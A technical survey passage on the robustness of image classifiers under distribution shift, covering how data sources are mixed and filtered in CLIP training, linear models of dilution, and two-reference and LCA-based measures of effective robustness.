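Replacing 13 million photographs, less than a quarter of the total, lowered accuracy on photographs by under one point and raised it on renditions by 23 points. The mixture is clearly better than photographs alone for someone who needs both. These are raw accuracies, so they don't contradict the dilution effect. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured effective robustness, they found the same interpolation between sources as Nguyen and colleagues.

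They also varied the ratio at several dataset sizes and looked for the best overall result, which they defined as the point farthest from zero when accuracy on photographs is plotted against accuracy on renditions. Mixtures beat both pure datasets at every size. The paper's text gives the best range as one to three photographs per rendition, while a figure caption gives it as one to three renditions per photograph, but equal numbers fall within both ranges. If the mixtures' accuracies lay on a straight line between those of the pure datasets, no mixture could beat both by this measure. The curve must therefore bulge outwards, so the straight-line example above underestimates the value of mixing when the goal is accuracy on both kinds of image. They had only 16 million renditions, so they could test equal numbers only up to about 32 million pairs.

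In another replication, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, on ImageNet and on combinations of the two in various ratios (*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*). They tested the classifiers on CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of images with CIFAR-10's classes. With CIFAR-10 as the only reference test set, average effective robustness was −1.65 points for the CIFAR-10 models, 3.91 for the ImageNet models and, again in between, −0.64 for the models trained on both.

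When Shi and colleagues predicted shifted accuracy from both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet accuracy, the three averages became −0.76, 0.56 and 0.03, and the gap between the two sources shrank from about 5.6 points to 1.3. This left much less robustness to dilute, so the size of the dilution effect depends partly on the reference test set. Nguyen and colleagues used ImageNet as the reference for all six web sources, and their results may be sensitive to that choice.

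The strongest evidence in favour of diverse data comes from Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained CLIP models mostly on photographs, then added clip art, infographics, paintings and very simple doodles while keeping the datasets at comparable sizes. Accuracy on a set of sketches rose from 19.5% to 30.1%, although they had added no sketches from that set. Effective robustness also improved. Adding the other styles did not help on doodles.

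This result is consistent with dilution, which also predicts that a mixture will beat its weaker ingredients. Kempf and colleagues compared the mixture with photographs alone, which are probably a poor source for learning to recognise sketches. To refute dilution, the mixture would have to beat models trained only on clip art or only on paintings, but all their training sets included photographs. When they added styles one after another, some helped a lot, some helped little, and a few slightly lowered accuracy. Their support for diversity is therefore compatible with the warning by Nguyen and colleagues against random mixing, because the effect of an added source depends on how its images relate to the test.

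Even training images in the same style as the test images can lower accuracy. Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some object classes to the training data and tested the model on sketches of other classes, with both groups of class names available as answers. Accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected that the model had learned to associate sketches with the classes it had seen sketched. When they instead added sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. Anyone adding sketches to a dataset therefore needs to check which objects they show as well as their style.

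## A linear model of dilution and filtering

To explain dilution, Nguyen and colleagues analysed a simple classifier that separates two classes with a single vector of weights. They proved that, in this setting, models trained on one source follow a linear trend, a mixture's slope lies between the slopes of its sources, and filtering with a more robust model raises the slope. Miller and colleagues had already derived a linear trend in a similar setting, but their classifier didn't depend on training data, so their analysis couldn't show how the choice of data affects the slope.

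### Two classes and one direction

Each example consists of a vector x with d entries and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

x = yθ + (‖θ‖/ρ) z

Examples of one class centre on the vector θ, and examples of the other class centre on −θ. The vector z is noise, with independent entries of mean zero and variance one. The signal-to-noise ratio is ρ². Each data source and each test set has its own θ and ρ. For example, the features that separate teapots from brooms may differ somewhat between photographs and sketches, which would give the two kinds of image different directions θ.

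The classifier predicts the sign of the inner product ⟨x, θ̂⟩, where θ̂ is its estimate of θ. The simplest way to train it is to average yx over the n training examples. Multiplying by the label turns the negative examples around, so they all centre on θ, and averaging shrinks the noise by a factor of √n:

θ̂ = θ + (ξ‖θ‖/(ρ√n)) z

Simple averaging corresponds to ξ = 1, and other values of ξ represent training methods that leave more or less noise in the weights.

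### Why the amount of data cancels

Consider a test set with direction θ_t and signal strength ρ_t. The classifier is right about an example when the score y⟨x, θ̂⟩ is positive. Its accuracy follows in three steps, for a large number of dimensions d and a number of examples that grows in proportion to d, with n/d = α²:

1. The average score is ‖θ‖ ‖θ_t‖ cos(θ_t, θ), which is larger when the training data and the test set point in similar directions.
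2. The spread of the scores is the size of the test noise, ‖θ_t‖/ρ_t, times the length of θ̂. Because of the noise left over from training, this length is ‖θ‖ √(1 + 1/κ²), where κ = ρα/ξ.
3. The score adds up many small independent noise terms, so it is approximately normal. Accuracy is therefore Φ(average/spread), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probit transform undoes Φ, which leaves the ratio itself:

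probit accuracy = cos(θ_t, θ) · ρ_t · κ/√(1 + κ²)

The amount of data and the training method enter only through κ. The factor containing κ is the same for every test set, so it cancels when one probit accuracy is divided by another. With ID (in-distribution) for the reference test set and OOD (out-of-distribution) for the shifted one, all models trained on a source with direction θ lie on a line through the origin with

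slope = cos(θ_OOD, θ) ρ_OOD / (cos(θ_ID, θ) ρ_ID)

This adds a theoretical reason for using the probit scale to the empirical one. The slope depends on the difficulty of the two test sets, through ρ, and on their similarity to the training data, through the cosines. Because the line has no intercept, a slope closer to one means more effective robustness at any accuracy above chance. The formula may also explain why all six web sources gave the same trend on ImageNet-V2. If a shifted test set points in almost the same direction as the reference set, the cosines cancel too, and every source has a slope of about ρ_OOD/ρ_ID.

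Nguyen and colleagues' formula for probit accuracy has κ where the one above has κ/√(1 + κ²), because their proof leaves out the part of the test noise that lies along θ. The omission doesn't affect the slope, but it overstates accuracy, which matters when judging whether a mixture's benefits outweigh the dilution. Under their formula, accuracy approaches 100% as training data grows without limit, but noise in the test examples keeps it below Φ(ρ_t cos(θ_t, θ)).

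### Why a mixture lies between its sources

Training on a mixture of two sources averages their directions. If a share w of the examples comes from source A and the rest from source B, the classifier estimates

θ_mix = wθ_A + (1 − w)θ_B

Let s_A and s_B be the slopes of the two sources, and let b_A and b_B be the components of θ_A and θ_B along the reference direction θ_ID. Substituting θ_mix into the slope formula gives

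slope of the mixture = [w b_A s_A + (1 − w) b_B s_B] / [w b_A + (1 − w) b_B]

This slope is a weighted average of s_A and s_B, so it lies between them. The result requires only that b_A and b_B are positive, meaning that each source alone gives better-than-chance accuracy on the reference test. Nguyen and colleagues prove the same result by showing that the slope moves in only one direction as the share of one source grows.

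A source's weight depends on its number of examples, and is larger if its signal is stronger or if it resembles the reference test more closely. An equal mixture of two sources can therefore have a slope far from the midpoint between their separate slopes.

In this setting, averaging the outputs of two linear classifiers is the same as averaging their weights, so input mixing and output mixing are equivalent. This fits the experiments in which averaged predictions followed the same line as a model trained on the combined data.

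### A worked example

Nguyen and colleagues give no numerical example, but the formulas make it easy to construct one. Suppose that the reference direction is at 0° and the shifted direction at 60°. Source A is at 10°, close to the reference, and source B is at 40°, closer to the shifted test. Both sources have signals of equal length and the same κ, with ρ_ID = 1 and ρ_OOD = 0.7. The slopes are

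- A: 0.7 × cos 50°/cos 10° ≈ 0.46
- B: 0.7 × cos 20°/cos 40° ≈ 0.86
- equal mixture, at 25°: 0.7 × cos 35°/cos 25° ≈ 0.63

Calculating the mixture's accuracy also requires its signal-to-noise ratio, κ. The formula for κ in Nguyen and colleagues' paper mistakenly sums the noise power of all the samples instead of averaging it. As printed, it implies that doubling a dataset would not help, because the noise would grow as fast as the data. The formula also uses the symbols for the test sets' signal strengths instead of those for the training sources. Neither error affects the theorem about slopes. With the noise power averaged, the equal mixture has a κ about 3% lower than that of a single source of the same size, because averaging two vectors that point in different directions gives a slightly shorter vector. Doubling the size then multiplies κ by √2.

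The table gives accuracy on the shifted test, calculated first with the formula as Nguyen and colleagues print it and then with all of the test noise included. The κ in each heading is the value for a single source.

| Training data | Slope | Printed formula, κ = 1 | All test noise, κ = 1 | All test noise, κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.46 | 67.4% | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| B alone | 0.86 | 74.5% | 67.9% | 61.6% |
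| Equal mixture, same total size | 0.63 | 71.0% | 65.5% | 59.8% |
| Equal mixture, double size | 0.63 | 78.3% | 67.8% | 62.7% |

Replacing half of B with examples from A always lowers shifted accuracy. Adding A to all of B can raise it, even though the slope falls from 0.86 to 0.63. In the last column, the double-size mixture scores 1.1 points more than B alone on the shifted test and is the better model, although it is less robust for its accuracy. It scores 69.5% on the reference test, and a model on B's line with the same reference accuracy would score 67.0% on the shifted test, 4.3 points more than the mixture. Reaching 69.5% on the reference test with B alone would take about 3.2 times as many examples from B.

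When all of the test noise is included, the double-size mixture beats B only if κ is below about 0.97, and it does slightly worse than B at κ = 1. The printed formula omits some of this noise, so it predicts that the mixture would win with any amount of data. Extra data from a less robust source helps most when data is scarce. Once B has enough examples to estimate its own direction well, adding A mainly turns the classifier away from the direction that works on the shifted test.

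### Filtering with a more robust model

The same geometry gives a reason to filter data with an existing model. Suppose a developer has a noisy pool and a pre-trained classifier whose slope is closer to one than that of a model trained on the whole pool. The developer scores each example by the inner product of yx with the pre-trained weights, and keeps it with a probability that never falls as the score rises. A hard cut-off, such as the CLIP score of 0.3 used for LAION, is a special case.

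Nguyen and colleagues assume that the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in all directions. Selecting on the score then changes the data only along the pre-trained model's direction. In every other direction the examples keep the distribution they had. The average of the filtered data is therefore

θ_filtered = θ_pool + c · θ_pretrained

with c greater than zero as long as the score has some effect on the selection. This has the same form as a mixture of the original pool and a second source that points in the pre-trained model's direction. The theorem on mixtures then implies that the filtered data has a higher slope than the pool, and at most the slope of the pre-trained model.

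For example, suppose the pool points in A's direction and the pre-trained model in B's, with ρ = 1 for the pool. Keeping the highest-scoring 30% of examples shifts the average by about 1.16 times the length of θ, which raises the slope from 0.46 to 0.65. Keeping only the top 1% raises it to 0.73, still below the pre-trained model's 0.86. The gain comes from examples whose noise happens to align with the pre-trained weights, so the new classifier partly copies the old one. This is also why the slope can't exceed the pre-trained model's, and so the theorem can't account for a filtered dataset that produces a model more robust than the one that filtered it. By the same reasoning, filtering with a less robust model lowers the slope.

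Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the theorem may explain why LAION works well, since Schuhmann and colleagues filtered LAION with OpenAI's CLIP. The explanation requires CLIP to have a higher slope than a model trained on the unfiltered pairs from Common Crawl. Nguyen and colleagues did not train such a model, and they say that this premise remains to be shown, though CLIP's robustness makes it plausible. The theorem also covers only the slope, so it can't be used to determine whether keeping the discarded pairs would have improved accuracy more than filtering did.

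### Filtering out mismatched captions

Much of the noise in web data comes from captions that have nothing to do with their images, which a model with labels instead of text can't represent. Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, analysed this problem directly. In their model, an image and its text each depend on a short list of r numbers that describes their content:

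image = U · c + noise, text = V · c′ + noise

The matrices U and V turn content into image and text data. The pair matches (c′ = c) with probability η, and otherwise the text has independent, random content. The analysis centers on η, the fraction of clean pairs. Training has to recover the subspaces that U and V span, and Pareek and colleagues measure the error by the angles between the true and learned subspaces.

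Pareek and colleagues use linear encoders and a linear version of the contrastive loss, so the solution depends only on how image and text entries vary together across the dataset. Mismatched pairs contribute nothing to this on average, so the signal is proportional to η, the fraction of pairs that match, while random fluctuations stay at about 1/√n for n pairs. The error without filtering is therefore proportional to 1/(η√n), and they prove that it can't be better than this in general.

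Their filtering procedure needs no outside model:

1. Train a teacher on half of the pairs.
2. Score each pair in the other half by the similarity that the teacher gives to its image and text, and keep the pairs above a threshold.
3. Train a new model on the pairs that remain.

This avoids the unproved premise in the explanation of LAION, because the teacher learns from the same noisy data as the unfiltered model. If p is the fraction of pairs kept and m their average score, the error is proportional to

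(r/m) · 1/√(pn)

apart from factors that depend on the number of dimensions and the noise. A stricter threshold raises m but lowers p. Matched pairs have an average score of r and mismatched pairs an average of zero, so a threshold of r/2 keeps mainly matched pairs when the two groups are well separated. This gives an error proportional to 1/√(ηn), the same rate as throwing out every mismatched pair by hand. Without a filter, halving the clean fraction quadruples the number of pairs needed for a given error. With this filter, it only doubles it.

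When η is below about 1/r², a threshold of zero does better. It keeps about half of the mismatched pairs, and the error becomes proportional to 1/√n regardless of the clean fraction, though with an extra factor of r. As in the two-class model, the mismatched pairs that pass the filter are useful because their image and text contents happen to agree to some extent. However, n must be at least of order 1/η², or the teacher learns too little to score the pairs.

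Pareek and colleagues checked the rates on 10 million simulated pairs, varying η from 1 to 0.001. The errors followed the predicted pattern until η became too small to satisfy the condition on n. They also varied the strictness of the filter in a simulation with 10,000 pairs and η = 0.3.

| Pairs kept | Average error (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 28.8 |
| 10% | 11.8 |
| 20% | 9.9 |
| 30% | 9.1 |
| 40% | 9.0 |
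| 50% | 8.7 |
| 100% | 16.5 |

The filtering threshold matters little in this simulation, provided it isn't extreme. Results from keeping anywhere from 30% to 50% of the data differed by less than the variation between runs, but keeping only 1% was worse than not filtering at all.

These results describe how accurately a model learns from a given number of pairs. They don't include a shifted test set, so they can't show whether filtering changes effective robustness. The error measure also treats images and texts separately. A method could do well on it by finding the main directions of variation in the images alone and in the texts alone, without using the pairing. This makes it less surprising that the error doesn't depend on η. Zero-shot classification also needs the image and text vectors to align, which this measure doesn't test. Pareek and colleagues discuss this weakness and describe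 measures that account for alignment, but their theorem uses the simpler one.

### What the linear models leave out

The model has only two classes, so each source has one direction and one slope. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and training on a source could make a model robust on animals but weak on tools. The two-class model also does not capture Kempf and colleagues' finding that adding sketches of some classes lowered accuracy on sketches of others.

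Linear classifiers can't learn new features, so one trained on a mixture has to compromise between the directions of its sources. In the two-class model, replacing examples from one source with examples from another changes probit accuracy almost in proportion to the share replaced. The results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues don't fit this, because replacing less than a quarter of their photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points. If probit accuracy had kept rising at that rate, training on renditions alone would have given about 98% on renditions, which is hard to believe when training on photographs alone gave only 39.7% on photographs. A neural network can probably learn some features for photographs and others for drawings, so it doesn't have to compromise as much. The linear model explains why a mixture's slope is intermediate, but it predicts the mixture's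 accuracy poorly.

Treating mismatched captions as random is another simplification. Pareek and colleagues also assume that every matched pair is equally useful, so their filter has no basis for selecting one kind of image over another. Real filters do select some kinds more than others, and Pareek and colleagues warn that filtering can worsen a dataset's biases when it selects some groups more than others.

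Finally, both analyses assume noise of equal strength in every direction, which real image features are unlikely to have. In the two-class model, this assumption makes the amount of training data cancel from the ratio of probit accuracies on the two test sets. Training leaves noise in the classifier that points in random directions, and if the test noise were uneven, its strength along those directions would differ from its strength along θ. If the unevenness also differed between the two test sets, the ratio would change as the training set grew, and the points would no longer lie on one line. Miller and colleagues identified this kind of change in covariance as a possible reason why adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images weakened the trend. Uneven noise also undermines the theorem on filtering. If noise along the pre-trained model's direction is correlated with noise in other directions,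 selecting for high scores also shifts the data in those directions. The filtered data could then have a lower slope than the original pool, even if the model used to filter it was more robust.

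## Comparing robustness when models learned from different data

Nguyen and colleagues used ImageNet as the reference test set when they compared all six web sources, although none of their models had trained on ImageNet. Shi and colleagues objected that the choice of reference test set can determine which models look robust.

Their main example compares 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC. They plotted the same ImageNet-V2 scores for these models twice, first against accuracy on ImageNet and then against accuracy on held-out YFCC images. In the first plot, the YFCC models' line lay above the ImageNet models' line at all but the lowest accuracies, so training on YFCC seemed to give more robustness. In the second, the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher.

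The order did not reverse on ImageNet-R. The YFCC models did better than the ImageNet models at the same ImageNet accuracy, and the two groups did about equally well at the same YFCC accuracy. ImageNet-V2 is probably the easiest test set on which to find a reversal, because Recht and colleagues copied ImageNet's collection procedure to make it. Its images resemble ImageNet's, so a model trained on ImageNet does well on them relative to its YFCC accuracy.

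### How a mismatch inflates the measure

A model tends to score lower on a reference test set that differs from its training data. Effective robustness is the model's actual accuracy on a shifted test set minus the accuracy predicted from its reference score, so a lower reference score raises effective robustness even if the actual accuracy is the same.

In a hypothetical example, accuracy on a shifted set depends equally on accuracy on an ImageNet test, x, and on a YFCC test, y:

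logit(shifted accuracy) = 0.5 · logit(x) + 0.5 · logit(y) − 0.5

Suppose an ImageNet model scores 60% on ImageNet and 50% on YFCC, a YFCC model scores the reverse, and both score 42.6% on the shifted set. A prediction based on ImageNet accuracy alone compares the YFCC model with an ImageNet model that also scores 50% on ImageNet. That ImageNet model might score 40% on YFCC, which gives it 33.1% on the shifted set, so the YFCC model appears to have 9.5 points of effective robustness. With YFCC as the reference, the ImageNet model appears to have the same 9.5 points, although the formula treats the two models identically.

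There is independent evidence that models trained on ImageNet have an advantage when tested on it. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2023) built an ImageNet-like test set, LAIONet, by searching LAION's captions for ImageNet's classes. Models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the two sets differed by only about 2 points, so LAIONet's images don't seem to be harder in general.

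### Two reference test sets and a plane

Shi and colleagues proposed using one reference test set for each training source. They call the resulting measure multi-ID effective robustness, where ID stands for in-distribution. For two sources the procedure has five steps:

1. Build a labelled test set from each source. ImageNet already has one. For YFCC, they searched users' tags for ImageNet class names, and for LAION they searched the whole caption. They kept an image only if it matched exactly one class, then set aside 50 images for each class with at least 100 matches. This gave 22,550 YFCC images in 451 classes and 20,400 LAION images in 408 classes, all excluded from training.
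2. Train models on each source alone, using random subsets to get a range of accuracies, and on mixtures of the two sources in several ratios.
3. Test every model on both reference sets and on the shifted set, counting only the classes that all the test sets share.
4. Fit a plane to the results on the logit scale by least squares. For accuracies x and y on the two reference sets, the predicted shifted accuracy is β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b).
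5. Subtract the prediction from the model's actual shifted accuracy.

This formula differs from the single-reference formula only in using a second accuracy to make the prediction. Taori and colleagues had allowed for such a change, noting that on some shifts the baseline might depend on properties other than standard accuracy.

The table compares the two measures for 107 models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million pairs from LAION, or on both. The robustness values, in percentage points, are averages over the 14 models trained on LAION alone.

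| Shifted test set | R², one reference | R², two references | LAION models' robustness, one reference | LAION models' robustness, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | – | – | 5.96 | 0.00 |

ImageNet accuracy alone explains little of the variation on renditions and sketches, but the two accuracies together explain almost all of it. Using both reduced the average prediction error on ImageNet-R from 9.23 points to 1.32. In the comparison with YFCC, where the initial gap was smaller, R² on ImageNet-R rose from 0.879 to 0.965, and the YFCC models' average effective robustness fell from 2.59 points to 0.77.

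Shi and colleagues calculated these single-reference values from a line fitted to all the models, whereas Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to ImageNet models only. Shi and colleagues' line therefore runs between the groups, and the ImageNet models have negative values, averaging −5.05 points in the LAION comparison. The full gap between LAION and ImageNet models was thus about 11 points with one reference and practically disappeared with two. The corresponding gap for YFCC shrank from about 4.2 points to 0.7.

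Part of the improvement in fit is automatic, because adding a predictor to a least-squares fit can't make it worse for the same models. If the ImageNet and LAION models formed two parallel lines, a plane would pass through both, however far apart they were on the shifted set. Models trained on mixtures of the two datasets are a better test because they could lie off that plane. When Shi and colleagues left these models out of the fit, the average error in predicting them was 1.56 points on ImageNet-R, 2.62 on ImageNet-Sketch and 2.91 on ObjectNet. Including them reduced the errors to 1.19, 2.03 and 1.47. The plane therefore predicts the mixtures fairly well, though less so on ObjectNet.

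### Models outside the fit

Shi and colleagues also tested models they had not used to fit the planes. Some came from OpenCLIP and others from the developers of SLIP, a method that combines CLIP with SimCLR's image-only training. Shi's team also fine-tuned its own CLIP models on ImageNet, in the usual way and with WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. The table gives effective robustness in percentage points, with averages over the four shifted sets.

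| Models | Web source | Average, one reference | Average, two references | ImageNet-R, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | YFCC | 5.98 | 1.26 | 3.12 |
| OpenCLIP | LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 | 7.49 |
| CLIP from SLIP's developers | YFCC | 5.35 | −1.34 | −1.86 |
| SLIP | YFCC | 10.56 | 3.19 | 5.75 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | YFCC | −0.99 | −0.25 | −1.82 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | LAION | −1.29 | 2.01 | 2.27 |
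| WiSE-FT | YFCC | 3.30 | 1.63 | 1.76 |
| WiSE-FT | LAION | 8.29 | 4.68 | 7.40 |

Effective robustness changed most for the OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, falling from 39.80 points to 7.49 on ImageNet-R, so the second reference accounts for most of their apparent advantage. But 7.49 points is still several times the typical error for the models in the fit, and is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that zero-shot CLIP models have no additional robustness. The OpenCLIP models are Vision Transformers trained on 400 million pairs, whereas the CLIP models used to fit the plane are ResNets trained on at most 15 million. The remaining advantage may come from extrapolating the plane so far beyond the data used to fit it, or from a real benefit of scale or architecture, and these results can't distinguish between these explanations.

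The plane also made some predictions worse. For ordinary fine-tuned LAION models on ImageNet-Sketch, the average error rose from 4.78 points with one reference to 7.50 with two. Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about the gains from SLIP and WiSE-FT, because it is unclear what counts as the training distribution when a model learned from altered images or has averaged weights.

### Dilution as a projection

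The plane gives another explanation of dilution. Suppose that models trained on a source s follow a straight line when their accuracies on the two reference sets are plotted against each other:

logit(y) = c_s · logit(x) + d_s

Substituting this into the formula for the plane gives

logit(shifted accuracy) = (w_x + w_y · c_s) · logit(x) + (b + w_y · d_s)

This is the linear trend in a plot of shifted accuracy against ImageNet accuracy alone. Its slope and height depend on the source through c_s and d_s, even though every model lies on the same plane. If a mixture has values of c and d between those of its two sources, its line falls between theirs. Dilution then appears because the two-dimensional plot omits the second reference accuracy.

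The averages fit this account. With one reference, the ImageNet–LAION mixtures averaged 3.32 points of effective robustness, between −5.05 for ImageNet and 5.96 for LAION. With two references, they averaged 0.16 points, close to the values for both sources. The average for the ImageNet–YFCC mixtures fell from 0.73 to −0.03.

These mixtures all combined ImageNet with one web source, while Nguyen and colleagues mostly mixed web sources with each other. Extending the explanation to a mixture of YFCC and LAION assumes that those models also share a plane. Whether or not the explanation holds for that mixture, a developer who replaces half of a LAION training set with YFCC pairs will still see a lower line when plotting ImageNet-R accuracy against ImageNet accuracy.

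In the linear model that Nguyen and colleagues used to explain dilution, accuracies also lie on a plane when plotted on the probit scale. A classifier trained on a mixture of two sources points in a weighted average of the two sources' directions, so its components along those directions determine its component along any other direction. Probit accuracy on a test is proportional to the classifier's component along the corresponding direction, so accuracy on the tests that match the two sources determines accuracy on every shifted test.

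The earlier worked example shows why this matters. Source A pointed at 10°, source B at 40° and the shifted test at 60°, and B's line had a slope of 0.86 against 0.46 for A. If each source has a matching reference test with ρ = 1, then

probit(shifted) ≈ −0.48 · probit(A test) + 1.07 · probit(B test)

Models trained on A, on B or on any mixture of the two satisfy this equation exactly, so they all have zero multi-ID effective robustness, even though B is a much better source for the shifted test. In the linear model, the residual is always zero, whether or not one source prepares a model better than the other. Neural networks may not behave this way, but the example shows that a plane can have small residuals even when there are large differences between sources.

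### What the second reference may remove

A test set drawn from LAION can contain renditions, such as paintings, which are the images that make LAION useful for robustness. Caption matching doesn't exclude them, because a caption like "watercolour of a teapot" matches the class "teapot". Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that renditions make up 8% to 14% of a deduplicated LAION, compared with about 1% of ImageNet's training images. If caption matching preserved LAION's share, the test set would contain roughly 1,600 to 2,800 renditions.

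Accuracy on this test set would then partly measure skill at recognising drawings and paintings. Using it to predict accuracy on ImageNet-R would subtract some of the benefit that a researcher wanted to measure. Similarly, if a language course improves reading by teaching vocabulary, comparing only students with equal vocabularies would hide its effect.

The results are consistent with this concern. Adding the second reference greatly improved the fit on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but helped much less on ObjectNet, which contains photographs. However, LAION accuracy also separates LAION models from ImageNet models for reasons unrelated to drawings, and the R² values can't show how much each reason contributes. A direct test would be to remove the renditions from the LAION test set and fit the plane again. If the gap on ImageNet-R reappeared, the renditions would have been hiding it.

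Shi and colleagues assume that the two training sources resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted sets. This is reasonable for ImageNet and YFCC, which both consist largely of Flickr photographs. It is harder to defend for ImageNet and LAION when the shifted set consists of sketches, because LAION also contains sketches. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't studied how the difference between reference sets affects the measure.

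Even if renditions do explain the result, the adjusted measure would still show that LAION models recognise drawings about as well as one would expect from models trained on drawings. That would be a good reason to train on LAION for classifying drawings, but weak evidence that the models can handle styles absent from their training data.

### Labels taken from captions

Caption matching also produces errors. For example, ImageNet's class "mouse" means the computer accessory, but a caption about a pet mouse could put a rodent in it. To guard against this, Shirali and Hardt used CLIP's text encoder to compare each caption containing a class name with the dictionary definition of that class, and kept only close matches. About 21 million LAION images had a class name in their captions, and 822,000 remained after this and some further checks. Shi and colleagues required a unique match but describe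 no check on meaning. They accept that human labelling would give better test sets, but argue that automatic labels already produce reasonable results.

Random label errors would lower every model's reference accuracy by a similar amount. Systematic errors are a bigger problem because a model trained on the same kind of captions may have learned them. This would raise its accuracy on its own reference set, and therefore the accuracy predicted for it on shifted data, making it look less robust.

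How images are selected for the test set also matters. ImageNet's annotators looked at each image before accepting it, while caption matching uses only the text. Shirali and Hardt argue that selecting images by looking at them favours typical examples of a class. In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's, and ImageNet-trained models did worse in the more varied classes. Versions of ImageNet-V2 whose images fewer annotators had accepted also resembled LAIONet more closely.

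A reference set made by caption matching differs from ImageNet in how its images were selected as well as where they came from. This especially complicates the comparison with YFCC. Many ImageNet pictures also came from Flickr, so some of the apparent mismatch between ImageNet and YFCC may come from the preferences of ImageNet's annotators. Selecting the images for both reference sets in the same way would make the comparison cleaner.

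### Private data and additional sources

Multi-ID effective robustness requires a test set from every training source, so it can't be calculated exactly for models with private training data. These include OpenAI's original CLIP models, whose robustness prompted much of this research. Nobody outside the company can set aside some of their training pairs for testing or train other models on mixtures containing those pairs.

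Comparing more sources also takes more work. Shi and colleagues compared only two at a time, and say that their method extends to any number in principle but would require more trained models to fit the baseline. For the six web sources, it would need six reference sets, a baseline with seven parameters, and enough mixtures to estimate those parameters. Each new test set can also reduce the number of classes they all share. Comparing the sources in pairs would avoid the large baseline but require 15 separate planes, and a source's residual could differ between planes.

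The adjusted measure is also a poor replacement for the original when all the models come from one source. Shi and colleagues compared how the two measures ranked models, using the matching test set as the single reference. The rankings usually agreed to some extent, but for LAION models on ImageNet-V2 they tended to be opposite (rank correlation −0.49). The researchers recommend multi-ID effective robustness for comparing models from different sources, and at most as a supplement when comparing models from the same source.

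### Keeping ImageNet as the reference

Whether to use one reference or two depends on the purpose of the measurement. A developer choosing a training source for a sketch classifier wants to know which source gives the best accuracy on sketches for a given ImageNet accuracy or a given amount of data. LAION's advantage over ImageNet on sketches counts for that purpose, even if LAION already contains similar sketches. A researcher who wants to know whether web training produces a general ability to handle unfamiliar images needs to account for what each model has already learned. A gap measured against a single reference isn't enough to establish that ability. Adding a second reference doesn't fully settle the question, because the residual on the plane can be zero even when the ability exists, if the second reference already reflects it.

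Later studies have often kept the single reference. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) studied only shifts from ImageNet because, as they acknowledged, no models were significantly more robust than the rest with YFCC as the reference. They then looked for internal differences between robust and non-robust models. In many of the robust CLIP models, a few entries of the image vector were far larger than the others. They measured this with kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and much higher when there are extreme ones. Kurtosis was near 3 in ordinary ImageNet classifiers and in CLIP models trained on ImageNet images with their original captions. It fell when they fine-tuned the robust models on ImageNet.

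The gap measured against ImageNet thus corresponds to a difference within the models. This doesn't settle the dispute, because only the robust models had trained on broad web data, so the extreme values could be a sign of either robustness or that training.

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) also used ImageNet images as the reference, but grouped them by visual factors such as pose, background and shape. It compared each model's accuracy on the images with a given factor to its accuracy on the whole collection. CLIP models trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes than those trained on OpenAI's private data, but less robust to variations in background and pose. (The paper calls OpenAI's data WIT, which is also the name of the Wikipedia dataset.) No source was best on every factor. The mismatch objection is weaker here, because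 unfamiliarity with ImageNet should lower a model's accuracy on both the subset and the whole. The method also works when the training data is private, but it can't measure robustness to paintings or sketches, which ImageNet's annotators tried to exclude.

Another proposal keeps ImageNet but replaces accuracy with the severity of a model's mistakes. In *LCA-on-the-Line*, Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that proposed the plane, object that the plane requires several evaluation runs for each model. Their measure uses WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. For each misclassified image, they find the most specific category that includes both the correct class and the predicted one, and calculate how much more specific the correct class is. Mistaking an ostrich for a crane gives a smaller distance than mistaking it for a lion, because ostriches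 and cranes are both birds. The model's LCA (lowest common ancestor) distance is the average over all its mistakes.

The comparison covered 75 models, 36 trained on ImageNet labels and 39 trained with language. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy under distribution shift each ImageNet measurement explained when a single line was fitted to all the models.

| Shifted test set | R², ImageNet accuracy | R², LCA distance |
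|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.962 | 0.339 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.075 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.020 | 0.779 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.009 | 0.704 |
| ObjectNet | 0.273 | 0.915 |

A CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder scored 57.9% on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for an ordinary ResNet-50, but its mistakes were milder, with an average distance of 6.33 against 6.54. On ImageNet-R, the CLIP model scored 56.2% and the ordinary model scored 36.1%.

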